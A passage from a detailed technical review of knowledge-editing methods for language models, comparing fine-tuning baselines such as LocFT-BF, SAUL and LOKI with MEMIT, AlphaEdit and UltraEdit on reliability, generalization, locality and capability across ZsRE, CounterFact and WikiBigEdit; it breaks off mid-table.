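The gains for FT-M and AdaLoRA were similar on the other models. On ZsRE, FT-M's reliability rose from 41.1 to 100 with Mistral and from 58.7 to 99.8 with Qwen. AdaLoRA's rose from 2.5 to 88.5 with Mistral and from 3.4 to 90.6 with Qwen. A researcher who tried only depth-first AdaLoRA would reasonably have concluded that the method could not store facts.

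FT-L and RoseLoRA failed in either order, but for opposite reasons. FT-L trained the model toward the wrong target and changed it enough to ruin its general abilities. RoseLoRA left the capability score almost unchanged, which suggests the model barely changed and fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that RoseLoRA had too few trainable weights.

To see when FT-M lost its edits, they also divided the 1,000 ZsRE edits into five groups of 200 and trained Llama-3-8B on one group after another in the depth-first order. At the end, the model reproduced 51% of the first group, 71% of the second, 76% of the third, 86% of the fourth and 96% of the last. The model had learned the early edits and then forgotten many of them. After five breadth-first passes, the success rate was between 97% and 99% in every group.

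This is strong evidence that the order of training caused much of the forgetting, since the model, data and batch size were the same. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), a separate study of edits written as ordinary text, also suggests that poor settings may explain earlier failures of fine-tuning.

### The separate effect of batch size

With breadth-first training, FT-M's capability score was still 39.3, about 18 points below the unedited model's. Switching to breadth-first training lowered capability in three of the 12 comparisons, which covered FT-M and AdaLoRA on three models and two datasets. The largest drop was from 49.9 to 39.3, for AdaLoRA on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact.

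Yang and colleagues suspected that the remaining damage came from updating the weights after every single edit. The gradient for one edit reflects quirks of that prompt and answer, and averaging over a mini-batch cancels some of them out. When they increased the batch size while keeping the breadth-first order, FT-M's capability rose substantially and overtook AdaLoRA's. They argue that AdaLoRA gained less because its low rank already limits how much an update can disturb the model.

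Larger batches also mean fewer updates, which may account for part of the gain. Five passes over 1,000 edits take 5,000 updates with a batch size of 1, but 50 with a batch size of 100. Specialized editors, too, tend to get worse as the number of updates grows. The batch-size experiment doesn't separate the benefit of steadier gradients from that of fewer updates.

Generalization fell as batches grew, slightly for FT-M and more noticeably for AdaLoRA. Yang and colleagues expect that extra training examples can make up for this, because each edit in their experiment came with only one question and answer.

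### What the order of training does not explain

Some early fine-tuning baselines trained on many edits together. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on 10,000 edits in about half an hour. They replaced the hard cap with weight decay, a softer restraint, and tuned its strength for that number of edits. Reliability was nearly perfect, but locality was low.

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) used a similar baseline and trained it for five epochs (full passes over the edits). It reports that more epochs usually raised reliability and generalization but lowered locality. Zhu and colleagues had also found that accuracy on unchanged facts fell as they changed more facts, even though they trained in mini-batches over ten epochs.

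The early papers had therefore found two separate problems. Depth-first training made models forget their edits, while training on all the edits together preserved them but damaged other facts. The controlled experiment largely solves the first problem but provides much less evidence on the second, because Yang and colleagues measured capability instead of locality.

### Edits that arrive over time

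The breadth-first runs also had all 1,000 edits available from the start, an advantage that a deployed system would lack. News arrives over months, and a model updated in January can't train on the result of an election in June. Depth-first training imitates this situation in an extreme form.

Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and they suggest two ways to handle a stream of edits. If every edit must take effect immediately, the operator can add it to the earlier edits and fine-tune on the whole set again. If some delay is acceptable, the operator can collect new edits and update the model in small batches. They consider both options feasible because fine-tuning is fast.

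The cost of the first option is easy to estimate. LocFT-BF, the method Yang and colleagues develop from these findings, took 0.27 seconds per edit when they trained Llama-3-8B on 3,000 ZsRE edits. A second implementation in LlamaFactory, a general fine-tuning library, took 0.04 seconds. If the operator retrains on everything after each group of b edits, reaching N edits means processing this many in total:

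N(N/b + 1)/2

The following table gives a hypothetical example, assuming 3,000 edits in total and the same time per edit for every training set size.

| Retraining | Edits processed | At 0.27 seconds each | At 0.04 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 3,000 | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| After every 100 edits | 46,500 | 3.5 hours | 31 minutes |
| After every 10 edits | 451,500 | 34 hours | 5 hours |
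| After every edit | 4,501,500 | 14 days | 2 days |

Retraining after every edit is possible if edits arrive slowly, but it is wasteful. Retraining after every 100 edits is much more practical. In the same tests, AlphaEdit took 12.31 seconds per edit, or about 10 hours for 3,000 edits, roughly three times as long as retraining after every 100. UltraEdit took 0.22 seconds per edit, or 11 minutes in total, so it would be about 19 times as fast as retraining after every 100.

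Total computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of edits if the group size stays the same. At 0.27 seconds per edit, reaching 100,000 edits in groups of 100 would take about 156 days. With 52 weekly groups instead, it would take about 8 days over the year. Fine-tuning on the accumulated set is practical at this scale only if updates are fairly infrequent.

The operator also has to keep all the edits. At 200 bytes each, 100,000 edits take only 20 megabytes, but the list needs maintenance. If someone replaces John Ternus at Apple, the operator has to remove the old edit, or the model will train on two different answers to the same prompt. It also makes sense to keep the original weights and start each run from them, so that changes from earlier runs don't accumulate. UltraEdit needs neither the old edits nor the original weights.

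Training on each new group alone would take much less compute than retraining on everything and wouldn't require keeping old edits, but a later group could overwrite an earlier one. Still, *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* reports that both AdaLoRA and MEMIT did better with several edits in a batch than with one at a time, and suggests collecting edits for this reason. This supports buffering, but it doesn't show that one group's edits will survive training on another group months later.

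### Fine-tuning baselines in 2026

Yang and colleagues posted their paper in September 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In their slides, they cited the weak fine-tuning results in the AlphaEdit and RLEdit papers as examples of the problem. Papers have nevertheless continued to use weak fine-tuning baselines.

The fine-tuning baseline in the BetaEdit paper is LoRA, trained on one edit at a time with no protection for earlier edits. Liu and colleagues measured its reliability at 48.0 after 300 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and 0 after 5,000. They gave every locate-then-edit method in the comparison information about past edits, but gave LoRA none. The results support their conclusion that editors need such information, but don't show how BetaEdit compares with fine-tuning that also revisits earlier edits.

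*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a one-layer version of FT-L without the cap. This baseline was tuned more carefully than usual, with a search over six layers and three learning rates. It outperformed the untrained model on all three of the paper's datasets but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning of more layers.

In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) also test one-layer fine-tuning, which they call a "lower bound on performance". They train the layer for 50 steps on each edit, with a batch size of 1 and the FT-M loss. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, this baseline scored 83 on reliability and 11 on locality, while their own editor, LOKI, scored 91 and 88.

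LOKI is itself a form of constrained fine-tuning. It trains by gradient descent on one edit at a time, chooses a few layers for each edit, and limits the size of the weight change. It also projects the gradient onto directions in which the original weight matrix has little or no effect. Without the layer selection, the projection and an extra loss term, LOKI scored 66 on reliability and 20 on locality. Restoring only the projection raised those scores to 78 and 85.

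These results qualify the case against depth-first training. A suitable constraint can prevent much of the forgetting over 1,000 edits while also protecting unrelated answers. But Eskandar and colleagues compared LOKI only with methods that also made one edit at a time, so their results don't show whether it would beat breadth-first fine-tuning on the same edits. LOKI is also slow, averaging 17.6 seconds per edit in a separate test on longer texts.

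## Training on answer tokens, rewordings and unrelated facts

Returning to every edit on each pass keeps a model from forgetting its edits, but it doesn't protect facts outside the training set. Gangadhar and Stratos had worked on protecting those facts more than a year before Yang and colleagues examined the order of training. They trained on all 10,000 edits together and changed what the training examples contained. They described the method in a preprint, *Model Editing by Pure Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024), and published the final version in August 2024.

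### The objective and the training examples

If π is a prompt and o its answer, the method trains the weights θ to

minimize −Σ log p_θ(o | π), summed over all (π, o) in E ∪ P ∪ R

E is the set of requested edits, P is a set of pseudo-paraphrases, and R is a set of facts that must not change. The first row below is a real CounterFact record that changes a university's location from Ankara to Glasgow. The other two rows are invented to show the format.

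| Set | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| E, requested edits | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| P, pseudo-paraphrases | It rained for most of the week. The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| R, facts to keep | The headquarters of Nintendo is in | Kyoto |

The loss counts only the answer tokens. Naive fine-tuning, as Gangadhar and Stratos define it, minimizes the loss on the whole sentence, which splits into two parts:

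log p(π, o) = log p(π) + log p(o | π)

The first part trains the model to write "Gazi University" after "The headquarters of", which has nothing to do with the edit. Dropping it should focus the training on the new answer and reduce side effects. FT-M also leaves the prompt out of the loss.

Each pseudo-paraphrase is the original prompt with text generated by the unedited model placed before it, so the prompt itself isn't reworded. R contains random facts from the benchmark's training split, excluding any that the evaluation uses.

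Each edit came with 15 pseudo-paraphrases and 20 other facts, so 10,000 edits made 360,000 training examples. Gangadhar and Stratos trained GPT-J on them with LoRA in 2 to 3 hours on eight GPUs, or 16 to 24 GPU-hours. This was simpler than using MEMIT, but it didn't take less GPU time. In tests by Meng and colleagues, whose GPT-J experiments fit on one GPU, MEMIT took 7.4 hours for 10,000 edits. About 6.5 of those hours were spent finding the values for each edit one at a time, which could be done in parallel.

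### What each change contributed

Gangadhar and Stratos added the changes one by one. They took the results for the other editors from the MEMIT paper, which used the same 10,000 edits. FT-W is that paper's fine-tuning baseline, which trains one layer with weight decay. These are the ZsRE results:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
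| Naive fine-tuning | 99.9 | 98.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 |
| Answer-only loss | 97.6 | 91.7 | 32.9 | 58.3 |
| + pseudo-paraphrases | 99.9 | 98.7 | 29.9 | 56.1 |
| + unrelated facts | 99.9 | 97.0 | 35.6 | 62.0 |
| FT-W | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 42.1 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 50.7 |

And these are the results on CounterFact:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
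|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Answer-only loss | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| + pseudo-paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| + unrelated facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| FT-W | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

The naive run is the most informative result for the history of the subject. It trained on all the edits jointly, and on ZsRE it learned 99.9% of them and nearly all the rewordings. Its weakness was locality rather than forgetting. Locality fell from 27.0 to 21.4 on ZsRE and from 83.5 to 36.8 on CounterFact, which means that after training, the model preferred a false answer it had learned for another subject on 63% of CounterFact's neighboring subjects.

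CounterFact reliability was only 79.6 in the naive run, and it's not obvious why. Computing the loss only on answer tokens raised it to 97.1, which suggests that training on the prompt tokens had lowered it. But naive fine-tuning of layer 21 alone reached 99.9 with the prompt tokens still in the loss.

With the answer-only loss, locality rose by 11.5 points on ZsRE, to well above the unedited model's score, but fell by 2.1 points on CounterFact, so the loss did not reduce damage in general. Much of the ZsRE gain probably comes from practice with the question format.

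On CounterFact, training on pseudo-paraphrases raised generalization from 62.1 to 92.5. Adding unrelated facts then raised locality from 38.0 to 72.0, the largest effect of any change on that score.

Gangadhar and Stratos also tried adding DPO (direct preference optimization), a loss that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They used it to reward the model for ranking the new answer above the old one, which is what CounterFact measures. The edit score fell slightly, to 85.5.

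Wang, Lange and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment independently in *Better Call SAUL*, training all of GPT-J's weights instead of using LoRA and testing the two kinds of extra example separately. On CounterFact, answer-only training scored 62.4. Adding only pseudo-paraphrases raised this to 70.7, adding only unrelated facts raised it to 85.3, and adding both raised it to 86.6, almost the same as the original result. On ZsRE, unrelated facts alone barely changed the score (from 58.8 to 58.6), while pseudo-paraphrases raised it to 63.7.

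### How large the win over MEMIT was

On CounterFact, fine-tuning scored only 0.7 points higher than MEMIT. This lead came entirely from generalization, where fine-tuning was 5 points ahead. MEMIT did slightly better on locality.

The ZsRE lead is much larger, at 62.0 to 50.7, mostly because the fine-tuned model answered unrelated questions better than the original model did. If its locality had stayed at the original model's 27.0, its edit score would be 52.3. MEMIT's locality of 26.6 was closer to the original, so an operator who wants other answers to stay the same might prefer MEMIT's result.

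Gangadhar and Stratos also tested real changes, using 1,266 Wikidata facts modified after July 2022. Their fine-tuning method scored 68.5, MEMIT 67.3 and naive fine-tuning 55.8. This is a useful check on reliability and generalization because the facts are true and recent. It is a weak test of locality, because every method, including naive fine-tuning, scored between 44.5 and 46.9.

Fine-tuning appears to have matched MEMIT at this scale, whereas in the earlier comparisons the fine-tuning baseline had trailed MEMIT by 18 points on CounterFact.

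### Unrelated facts and MEMIT's covariance term

Why should a random selection of true statements protect facts that aren't in it? MEMIT's formula relies on the same idea. As before, suppose that the original matrix W₀ is the best fit to the old keys k_i and values m_i. The total error on these old associations after a change Δ is then

Σ ‖(W₀ + Δ)k_i − m_i‖² = Σ ‖W₀k_i − m_i‖² + tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on Δ, so all the damage is in the second. That term depends on the old facts only through C, MEMIT's summary of the old keys. MEMIT can therefore compress a large sample of text into C once, after which it doesn't need the text.

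Fine-tuning has no such shortcut because its loss depends on every later layer of the network, so it has to keep training the model on actual facts. When training on an edit disturbs one of these facts, the loss on that fact rises, and the next training step on it pushes the weights back.

In the earlier example with two weights, a stored fact had the key (1, 0), and an edit with the key (0.8, 0.6) had to raise its output by 1. Suppose training alternates between the edit and the stored fact, fitting each exactly before moving to the other. After one pass, the stored fact's output is back where it started and the edit's output has risen by 0.36. After two passes the rise is 0.59, and after ten it is 0.99. The weight change approaches (0, 1.667), which MEMIT's formula gives in one step.

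The two methods gave old facts a similar weight. MEMIT counts the average old key 15,000 times against 10,000 edits, a ratio of 1.5. Gangadhar and Stratos used 200,000 unrelated examples against 160,000 examples of edits and pseudo-paraphrases, a ratio of 1.25. Their losses differ, so these ratios are only loosely comparable. The ratio sets a trade-off in both methods. When Meng and colleagues raised MEMIT's weight on old keys, locality improved but reliability and generalization fell.

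Both methods also protect only what their samples represent. MEMIT's sample is 100,000 keys from ordinary Wikipedia text, while the fine-tuning sample is short factual statements in the benchmark's style. MEMIT preserves the matrix's previous outputs, right or wrong, while the fine-tuning loss pulls the model toward the correct answer. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, removes this last difference by penalizing departures from the original model's predictions.

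Zhu and colleagues had earlier mixed unchanged facts into the training when they edited BERT, but this did not stop the forgetting. They blamed an imbalance in the training that favored the modified facts. Gangadhar and Stratos used 20 unrelated facts for every edit, which may be why mixing worked for them, although their model and test were also different.

### Did the training facts resemble the test too closely?

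The locality test may have favored fine-tuning, which used unrelated facts from the benchmark's training split. MEMIT had no access to that split.

On CounterFact, the "unrelated" training facts closely resemble the locality questions, because those questions share the edit's relation and its old answer. For Gazi University, one locality question is "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in", and the answer is Ankara. The dataset has only about 34 relations, so 200,000 random picks would include nearly 6,000 examples of each relation on average. Many would concern headquarters, and some would have Ankara as the answer. The filter removes the exact facts in the test but leaves others of the same type.

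The filter was essential because the training facts would otherwise have included some of the test prompts. CounterFact's 21,919 records have ten locality prompts each, but only 82,650 of those prompts are distinct, so each one appears in between two and three records on average.

The results on the two benchmarks differ in the way we would expect if the objection were right. Training on unrelated facts helped much less on ZsRE, where the locality questions can be about anything (one is about when a strike in Australia ended). But there was also less damage to repair on ZsRE, so this evidence is weak.

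One reply to the objection is that access to the training split doesn't guarantee good locality. Meng and colleagues trained a version of MEND on CounterFact's training records. In single-edit tests on GPT-2 XL, its locality was 5.5, compared with 37.9 for the standard MEND.

The other reply, which I find more persuasive as a matter of practice, would be that operators can do the same thing.

A company that plans to update a model with thousands of new chief executives knows which relation it is editing and can easily collect other companies' chief executives to train on. The CounterFact result is good evidence that this protects the facts most at risk. It doesn't show what happens to relations missing from the training set, and testing that would require holding some relations out of training.

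The pseudo-paraphrases raise a milder version of the same worry, since CounterFact's reworded prompts can also begin with an irrelevant sentence. But MEMIT benefits in much the same way, because it puts random text before the prompt when it solves for each value.

### Repetitive text

The changes that raised the edit score also damaged the model's writing. The next table shows CounterFact results for two measures of freely generated text. Fluency measures variety of wording and falls when a model repeats itself. Consistency measures how closely text about an edited subject resembles Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. SAUL is Wang and colleagues' method.

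| Method | Edit score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 22.4 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 52.8 | 626.1 | 31.0 |
| Answer-only loss | 54.3 | 563.6 | 6.1 |
| + pseudo-paraphrases | 63.7 | 550.7 | 4.7 |
| + unrelated facts | 86.5 | 352.0 | 5.2 |
| + Wikipedia text | 84.8 | 609.2 | 29.2 |
| SAUL | 87.7 | 600.7 | 31.0 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

After naive fine-tuning, the model wrote as fluently as the original. Fluency began to decline with the answer-only loss and declined severely when unrelated facts were added. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on so few tokens makes the model focus too heavily on them. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model described a railway line's surroundings as "Melbourne Melbourne Melbourne".

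Gangadhar and Stratos repaired most of the damage by adding an ordinary language-modeling loss on random Wikipedia text, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for the editing loss. Fluency recovered to 609.2, but the edit score fell to 84.8. The fine-tuned model was then slightly behind MEMIT on the edit score and fluency, and well behind on consistency.

SAUL gets a similar effect without a separate loss. It appends a random true sentence to each edit and trains on the new answer and the added sentence together, so the model learns to return to normal prose after the answer. SAUL uses no pseudo-paraphrases, because Wang and colleagues found that they made the model's writing worse. SAUL's edit score was 1.9 points higher than MEMIT's, but its fluency and consistency were lower.

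### Single edits and general capability

ROME still outperformed fine-tuning on single CounterFact edits. On GPT-2 XL, it had an edit score of 89.2, compared with 83.1 for fine-tuning, and scored higher on generalization and locality. Fine-tuning did better on ZsRE, scoring 51.4 to ROME's 47.9. For these tests, Gangadhar and Stratos replaced the random facts with the 15 most similar ones they could find. They suggest that the choice of examples matters more when the training set is so small.

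They left testing general capability as the next step, and pointed to evidence that none of the editors in their comparison preserved it either. That defense was reasonable in early 2024 but has since weakened, because improved versions of MEMIT can now make thousands of edits with little loss on MMLU.

The choice of layers can also matter. When Wang and colleagues used SAUL to train only layers 3 to 8 instead of every layer, its CounterFact edit score rose from 87.7 to 89.8, but its scores on ZsRE and the recent Wikidata facts did not improve. They suspect that those layers suit CounterFact in particular, since Meng and colleagues had used that dataset to find them.

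## Choosing which weights to train, and the results up to 100,000 edits

Most fine-tuning baselines in this field train the layers that were chosen for ROME and MEMIT by causal tracing. Yang and colleagues saw no good reason to assume that these are also the best layers to train by gradient descent, so they ran a search.

They tested five choices of what to train in each layer: the whole layer, all the attention matrices, the whole MLP, W_in alone, or W_out alone. This gave 160 locations in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and 140 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. They trained each location separately on 1,000 ZsRE edits and measured reliability, generalization and capability. To save computing time, they measured capability only on MMLU, GSM8K and translation. They also tried training several layers or the whole model, but dropped both because the results were poor and the models lost general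 abilities.

### Almost any layer can learn the edits

Reliability was nearly perfect at almost every location in all three models, including the attention matrices. Training a whole layer, a whole MLP or all the attention matrices occasionally failed at particular layers. Training W_out gave the most consistent results.

Generalization varied much more. It peaked in the early layers (roughly 3 to 8), fell in the middle of the model, and had a smaller second peak around layers 20 to 25. Training a larger part of the layer also helped the model answer reworded prompts. But the model's capability held up best when only W_in or W_out was trained, and better when training changed later layers rather than early ones.

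No location was therefore best on every measure. Yang and colleagues prioritized capability, reasoning that extra training examples can improve generalization afterwards. They chose W_out in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B, all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and W_out in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, LocFT-BF, combines these choices with breadth-first training in mini-batches. In Llama-3-8B, it trains about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

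Their general advice is to train W_out in a later layer. Only the Llama choice follows it, but they report that later layers also work well in Qwen, so the advice is probably a decent default. Finding the best location for a new model still takes a search. LocFT-BF needs 0.27 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, so training all 160 locations at that speed would take about 12 hours, plus the time to run the benchmarks 160 times.

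### What this implies about where facts sit

In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues present the uniform reliability as a challenge to the hypothesis of "localized knowledge storage". This result undermines a practical assumption behind locate-then-edit methods, that an editor must find the layers holding a fact before it can change the model's answer. It is weaker evidence about where the model originally stored the fact.

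Each layer adds its output to the same running vector. Suppose layer 5 supplies "Tim Cook" when a model reads "Apple". Training layer 22 could add enough of "John Ternus" to outweigh it, and the model would pass the reliability test with the old association still intact in layer 5. Causal tracing is meant to find where the original answer comes from, but training may be able to override that answer at other layers, and the location study measures where this works.

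The generalization results also fit the older view better than the reliability results do. The early peak at layers 3 to 8 is close to the range that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, although the models are different. An early change may generalize better because it passes through most of the network, so later layers can use it in many contexts, while the effect of a late change may depend more on the exact prompt.

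A separate experiment suggests that the choice of layer affects damage more than learning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, built an editor on top of RLEdit that selects half of the candidate layers for each edit. They made 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time and compared the learned selection with random ones:

| Layers changed for each edit | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|
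| None (unedited model) | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| Random, with an update network trained on all layers | 81.0 | 30.3 |
| Random, with an update network trained on random layers | 80.1 | 33.6 |
| Chosen by HiEdit | 82.1 | 48.4 |

Choosing layers at random lowers reliability by only one or two points but locality by about 15 to 18, so a study that measured only reliability would have found almost no difference between the selections. HiEdit also tended to choose different layers for different subjects, with 20 and 24 for questions about singers' voices and 14 and 15 for causes of death. That comparison used only 32 edits, so it is only weak evidence that some kinds of fact have preferred layers.

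### Three thousand edits against six editors

For their main benchmark, Yang and colleagues drew 3,000 edits each from ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, a set of questions built from real changes to Wikidata. They removed any WikiBigEdit question that at least one of the three models could already answer. The edited model had to write each answer by itself, without teacher forcing, which is closer to ordinary use.

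The rivals were MEMIT, WISE, AlphaEdit, RLEdit, UltraEdit and RECT, a variant of ROME that keeps only the largest relative weight changes from each edit. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on ZsRE:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.26 |
| MEMIT | 26.23 | 23.30 | 25.67 |
| RECT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 14.98 |
| WISE | 4.17 | 3.50 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50 | 40.57 | 54.71 |
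| RLEdit | 66.67 | 59.40 | 57.41 |
| UltraEdit | 34.93 | 22.67 | 55.93 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97 | 75.83 | 57.04 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the best rival by an average of 33.7 points. The next table gives the strongest rival on each measure, which isn't always the same method, and how much the model's capability changed after editing with LocFT-BF.

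| Dataset and model | Reliability: LocFT-BF / best rival | Generalization: LocFT-BF / best rival | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, Llama | 99.0 / 66.7 (RLEdit) | 75.8 / 59.4 (RLEdit) | −0.2 |
| ZsRE, Mistral | 98.9 / 40.4 (UltraEdit) | 49.6 / 23.4 (UltraEdit) | −2.1 |
| ZsRE, Qwen | 98.9 / 54.6 (RLEdit) | 74.4 / 47.6 (RLEdit) | +0.6 |
| CounterFact, Llama | 99.7 / 94.3 (AlphaEdit) | 33.2 / 48.5 (MEMIT) | −0.1 |
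| CounterFact, Mistral | 99.7 / 57.6 (UltraEdit) | 39.5 / 28.2 (MEMIT) | −3.4 |
| CounterFact, Qwen | 99.7 / 68.4 (MEMIT) | 11.8 / 40.9 (MEMIT) | 0.0 |
| WikiBigEdit, Llama | 98.9 / 72.7 (UltraEdit) | 73.8 / 65.4 (UltraEdit) | −0.3 |
| WikiBigEdit, Mistral | 98.9 / 60.8 (RLEdit) | 75.0 / 46.5 (RLEdit) | −2.4 |
| WikiBigEdit, Qwen | 99.4 / 74.2 (UltraEdit) | 53.3 / 59.2 (UltraEdit) | +1.3 |

Consistency is a large part of LocFT-BF's advantage. It never lost more than 3.4 points of capability. AlphaEdit did respectably on Llama-3-8B, but on Mistral and Qwen its capability scores were between 14 and 18 on every dataset, which means the models were broken. UltraEdit preserved Mistral's capability better than LocFT-BF on ZsRE and CounterFact, but lost 19 points on WikiBigEdit.

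### Where LocFT-BF loses

LocFT-BF scored below another method on generalization in three of the nine combinations. The worst case was CounterFact on Qwen, where it answered 11.77% of the reworded prompts correctly, against MEMIT's 40.90%. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower CounterFact scores to the irrelevant text in the dataset's reworded prompts. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train on such prompts, while LocFT-BF was trained only on the bare prompt.

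To test this explanation, they added five randomly prefixed copies of each prompt to LocFT-BF's training data. Generalization rose from 33.2 to 50.9 on Llama, from 39.5 to 49.7 on Mistral and from 11.8 to 44.9 on Qwen. This put LocFT-BF ahead of MEMIT on all three models, but the margins of 2.5 points on Llama and 4.0 on Qwen are closer to a tie than a clear win. Capability changed by less than one point.

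The irrelevant prefixes can't explain the third loss, WikiBigEdit on Qwen, because only CounterFact has them. That loss disappeared in the LlamaFactory version of LocFT-BF, where generalization was 82.7 instead of 53.3.

Changing libraries also had a large effect on CounterFact with Llama, where generalization rose from 33.2 to 71.5 without any prefixed copies, a bigger gain than the copies had produced. Yang and colleagues suspect low-level differences, such as whether the software averages the loss over examples or over tokens, which gives edits with long answers more influence. If a detail like that can move a score by 38 points, a ten-point gap between two editors is weak evidence of which one generalizes better.

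LlamaFactory also allowed a direct comparison with full fine-tuning:

| Model and dataset | Method in LlamaFactory | Reliability | Generalization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ZsRE | Full fine-tuning | 98.5 | 87.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 95.1 | 79.1 | 56.0 |
| Mistral, ZsRE | Full fine-tuning | 96.4 | 87.4 | 16.1 |
| Mistral, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 95.0 | 71.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, WikiBigEdit | Full fine-tuning | 99.5 | 96.2 | 58.1 |
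| Qwen, WikiBigEdit | LocFT-BF | 98.3 | 82.7 | 59.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical use. That is plainly right for Mistral and probably for Llama, but not for Qwen. Qwen's capability score started at 58.5 and was 58.1 after full fine-tuning on WikiBigEdit and 59.1 after ZsRE, though it fell by about five points on CounterFact. Training every weight could be the better choice for an operator who wants Qwen to handle reworded questions.

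### From 3,000 edits to 100,000, and from 7 to 72 billion weights

Yang and colleagues next increased the number of ZsRE edits to 100,000 on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared LocFT-BF only with RLEdit and UltraEdit, the two other methods they judged to have preserved capability at 3,000 edits.

LocFT-BF stayed almost perfectly reliable up to 100,000 edits and maintained its capability. Its generalization declined as edits accumulated but remained well above that of RLEdit and UltraEdit. Those two methods had low reliability throughout, and their capability fell sharply after 20,000 edits. If the time per edit stayed at 0.27 seconds, LocFT-BF would take about seven and a half hours to make 100,000 edits to Llama-3-8B.

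To test larger models, they made 1,000 ZsRE edits to four sizes of Qwen2.5. Searching every location in the largest would have taken too much compute, so they trained W_out at the same relative depth as in the 7B model, a quarter of the way up. In the 80-layer 72B model, that is the twentieth layer.

| Model | Reliability | Generalization | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
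| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 83.4 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 77.9 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4 | 68.2 | 63.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 63.9 |

Model size barely affected reliability or capability, but generalization was 15 points lower in the largest model than in the smallest. Searching for the best location to train might have given better results. Training the seventh layer in every model gave similar reliability but lowered the 32B model's capability to 60.3, so even a crude adjustment for depth helped.

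They also made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B. Reliability was 99.80 and generalization 57.60, while capability fell from 64.84 to 62.54. This is a strong result for a method that changes one matrix in one layer, although the model failed on more than two in five reworded questions about the edited facts.

RLEdit and UltraEdit did worse on the 14B model than on the 7B. With 1,000 edits to layers at the same relative depth, RLEdit's reliability fell from 37.3 to 30.5 and UltraEdit's from 44.1 to 34.2. When Yang and colleagues kept the 7B model's layer numbers instead, the scores were 8.9 and 12.5. Much of the loss evidently came from the choice of layers, which nobody had tuned for these editors on the 14B model.

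### UltraEdit's two million edits

Gu and colleagues report much higher scores for UltraEdit than Yang and colleagues, who measured 34.9 after 3,000 edits. In Gu and colleagues' tests, its reliability on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B was 90.1 after 20,000 edits and 87.8 after 100,000. It scored between 66 and 72 on four models after 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, and they continued to two million edits on their own benchmark.

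The main difference is the scoring. Gu and colleagues call their measure exact match, but unedited models already scored between 27 and 44 on their ZsRE edits. Wang and colleagues' HiEdit paper describes the usual ZsRE measure as accuracy over all the answer's tokens. Its unedited Llama-3-8B scored 36.6, almost the same as the 36.8 Gu and colleagues report, so the two papers very likely used the same measure.

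That rule gives partial credit, which even an unedited model can receive. Suppose an edit changes someone's university to "Stanford University", and the unedited model would write "Harvard University". If each word is one token, the model gets the first token wrong. Under teacher forcing, the model is then given "Stanford" and correctly predicts "University", so it scores 50%.

Some of Gu and colleagues' sample outputs look like products of teacher forcing. When the correct answer was the French commune Plouguin, the edited model output "Saintouguin", which has the wrong beginning but the right ending. They mark this as a failure, but it would get partial credit under token accuracy.

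Gu and colleagues also had another language model judge whether the written answers were correct. With this judge, UltraEdit's reliability after the same 20,000 ZsRE edits fell from 90.1 to 52.9 on Llama-3-8B, from 85.3 to 24.5 on Mistral, and from 82.0 to 32.7 on Qwen. The judged scores average 36.7, and those of Yang and colleagues on the three models average 38.5, so the two papers agree far more than their headline claims suggest.

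A third group helps to separate scoring from the other differences. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, reran several editors on 3,000 edits, following the sampling procedure of Yang and colleagues but using teacher-forced token accuracy. Here are UltraEdit's scores for Llama-3-8B on ZsRE:

| Source | Edits | Scoring | Reliability |
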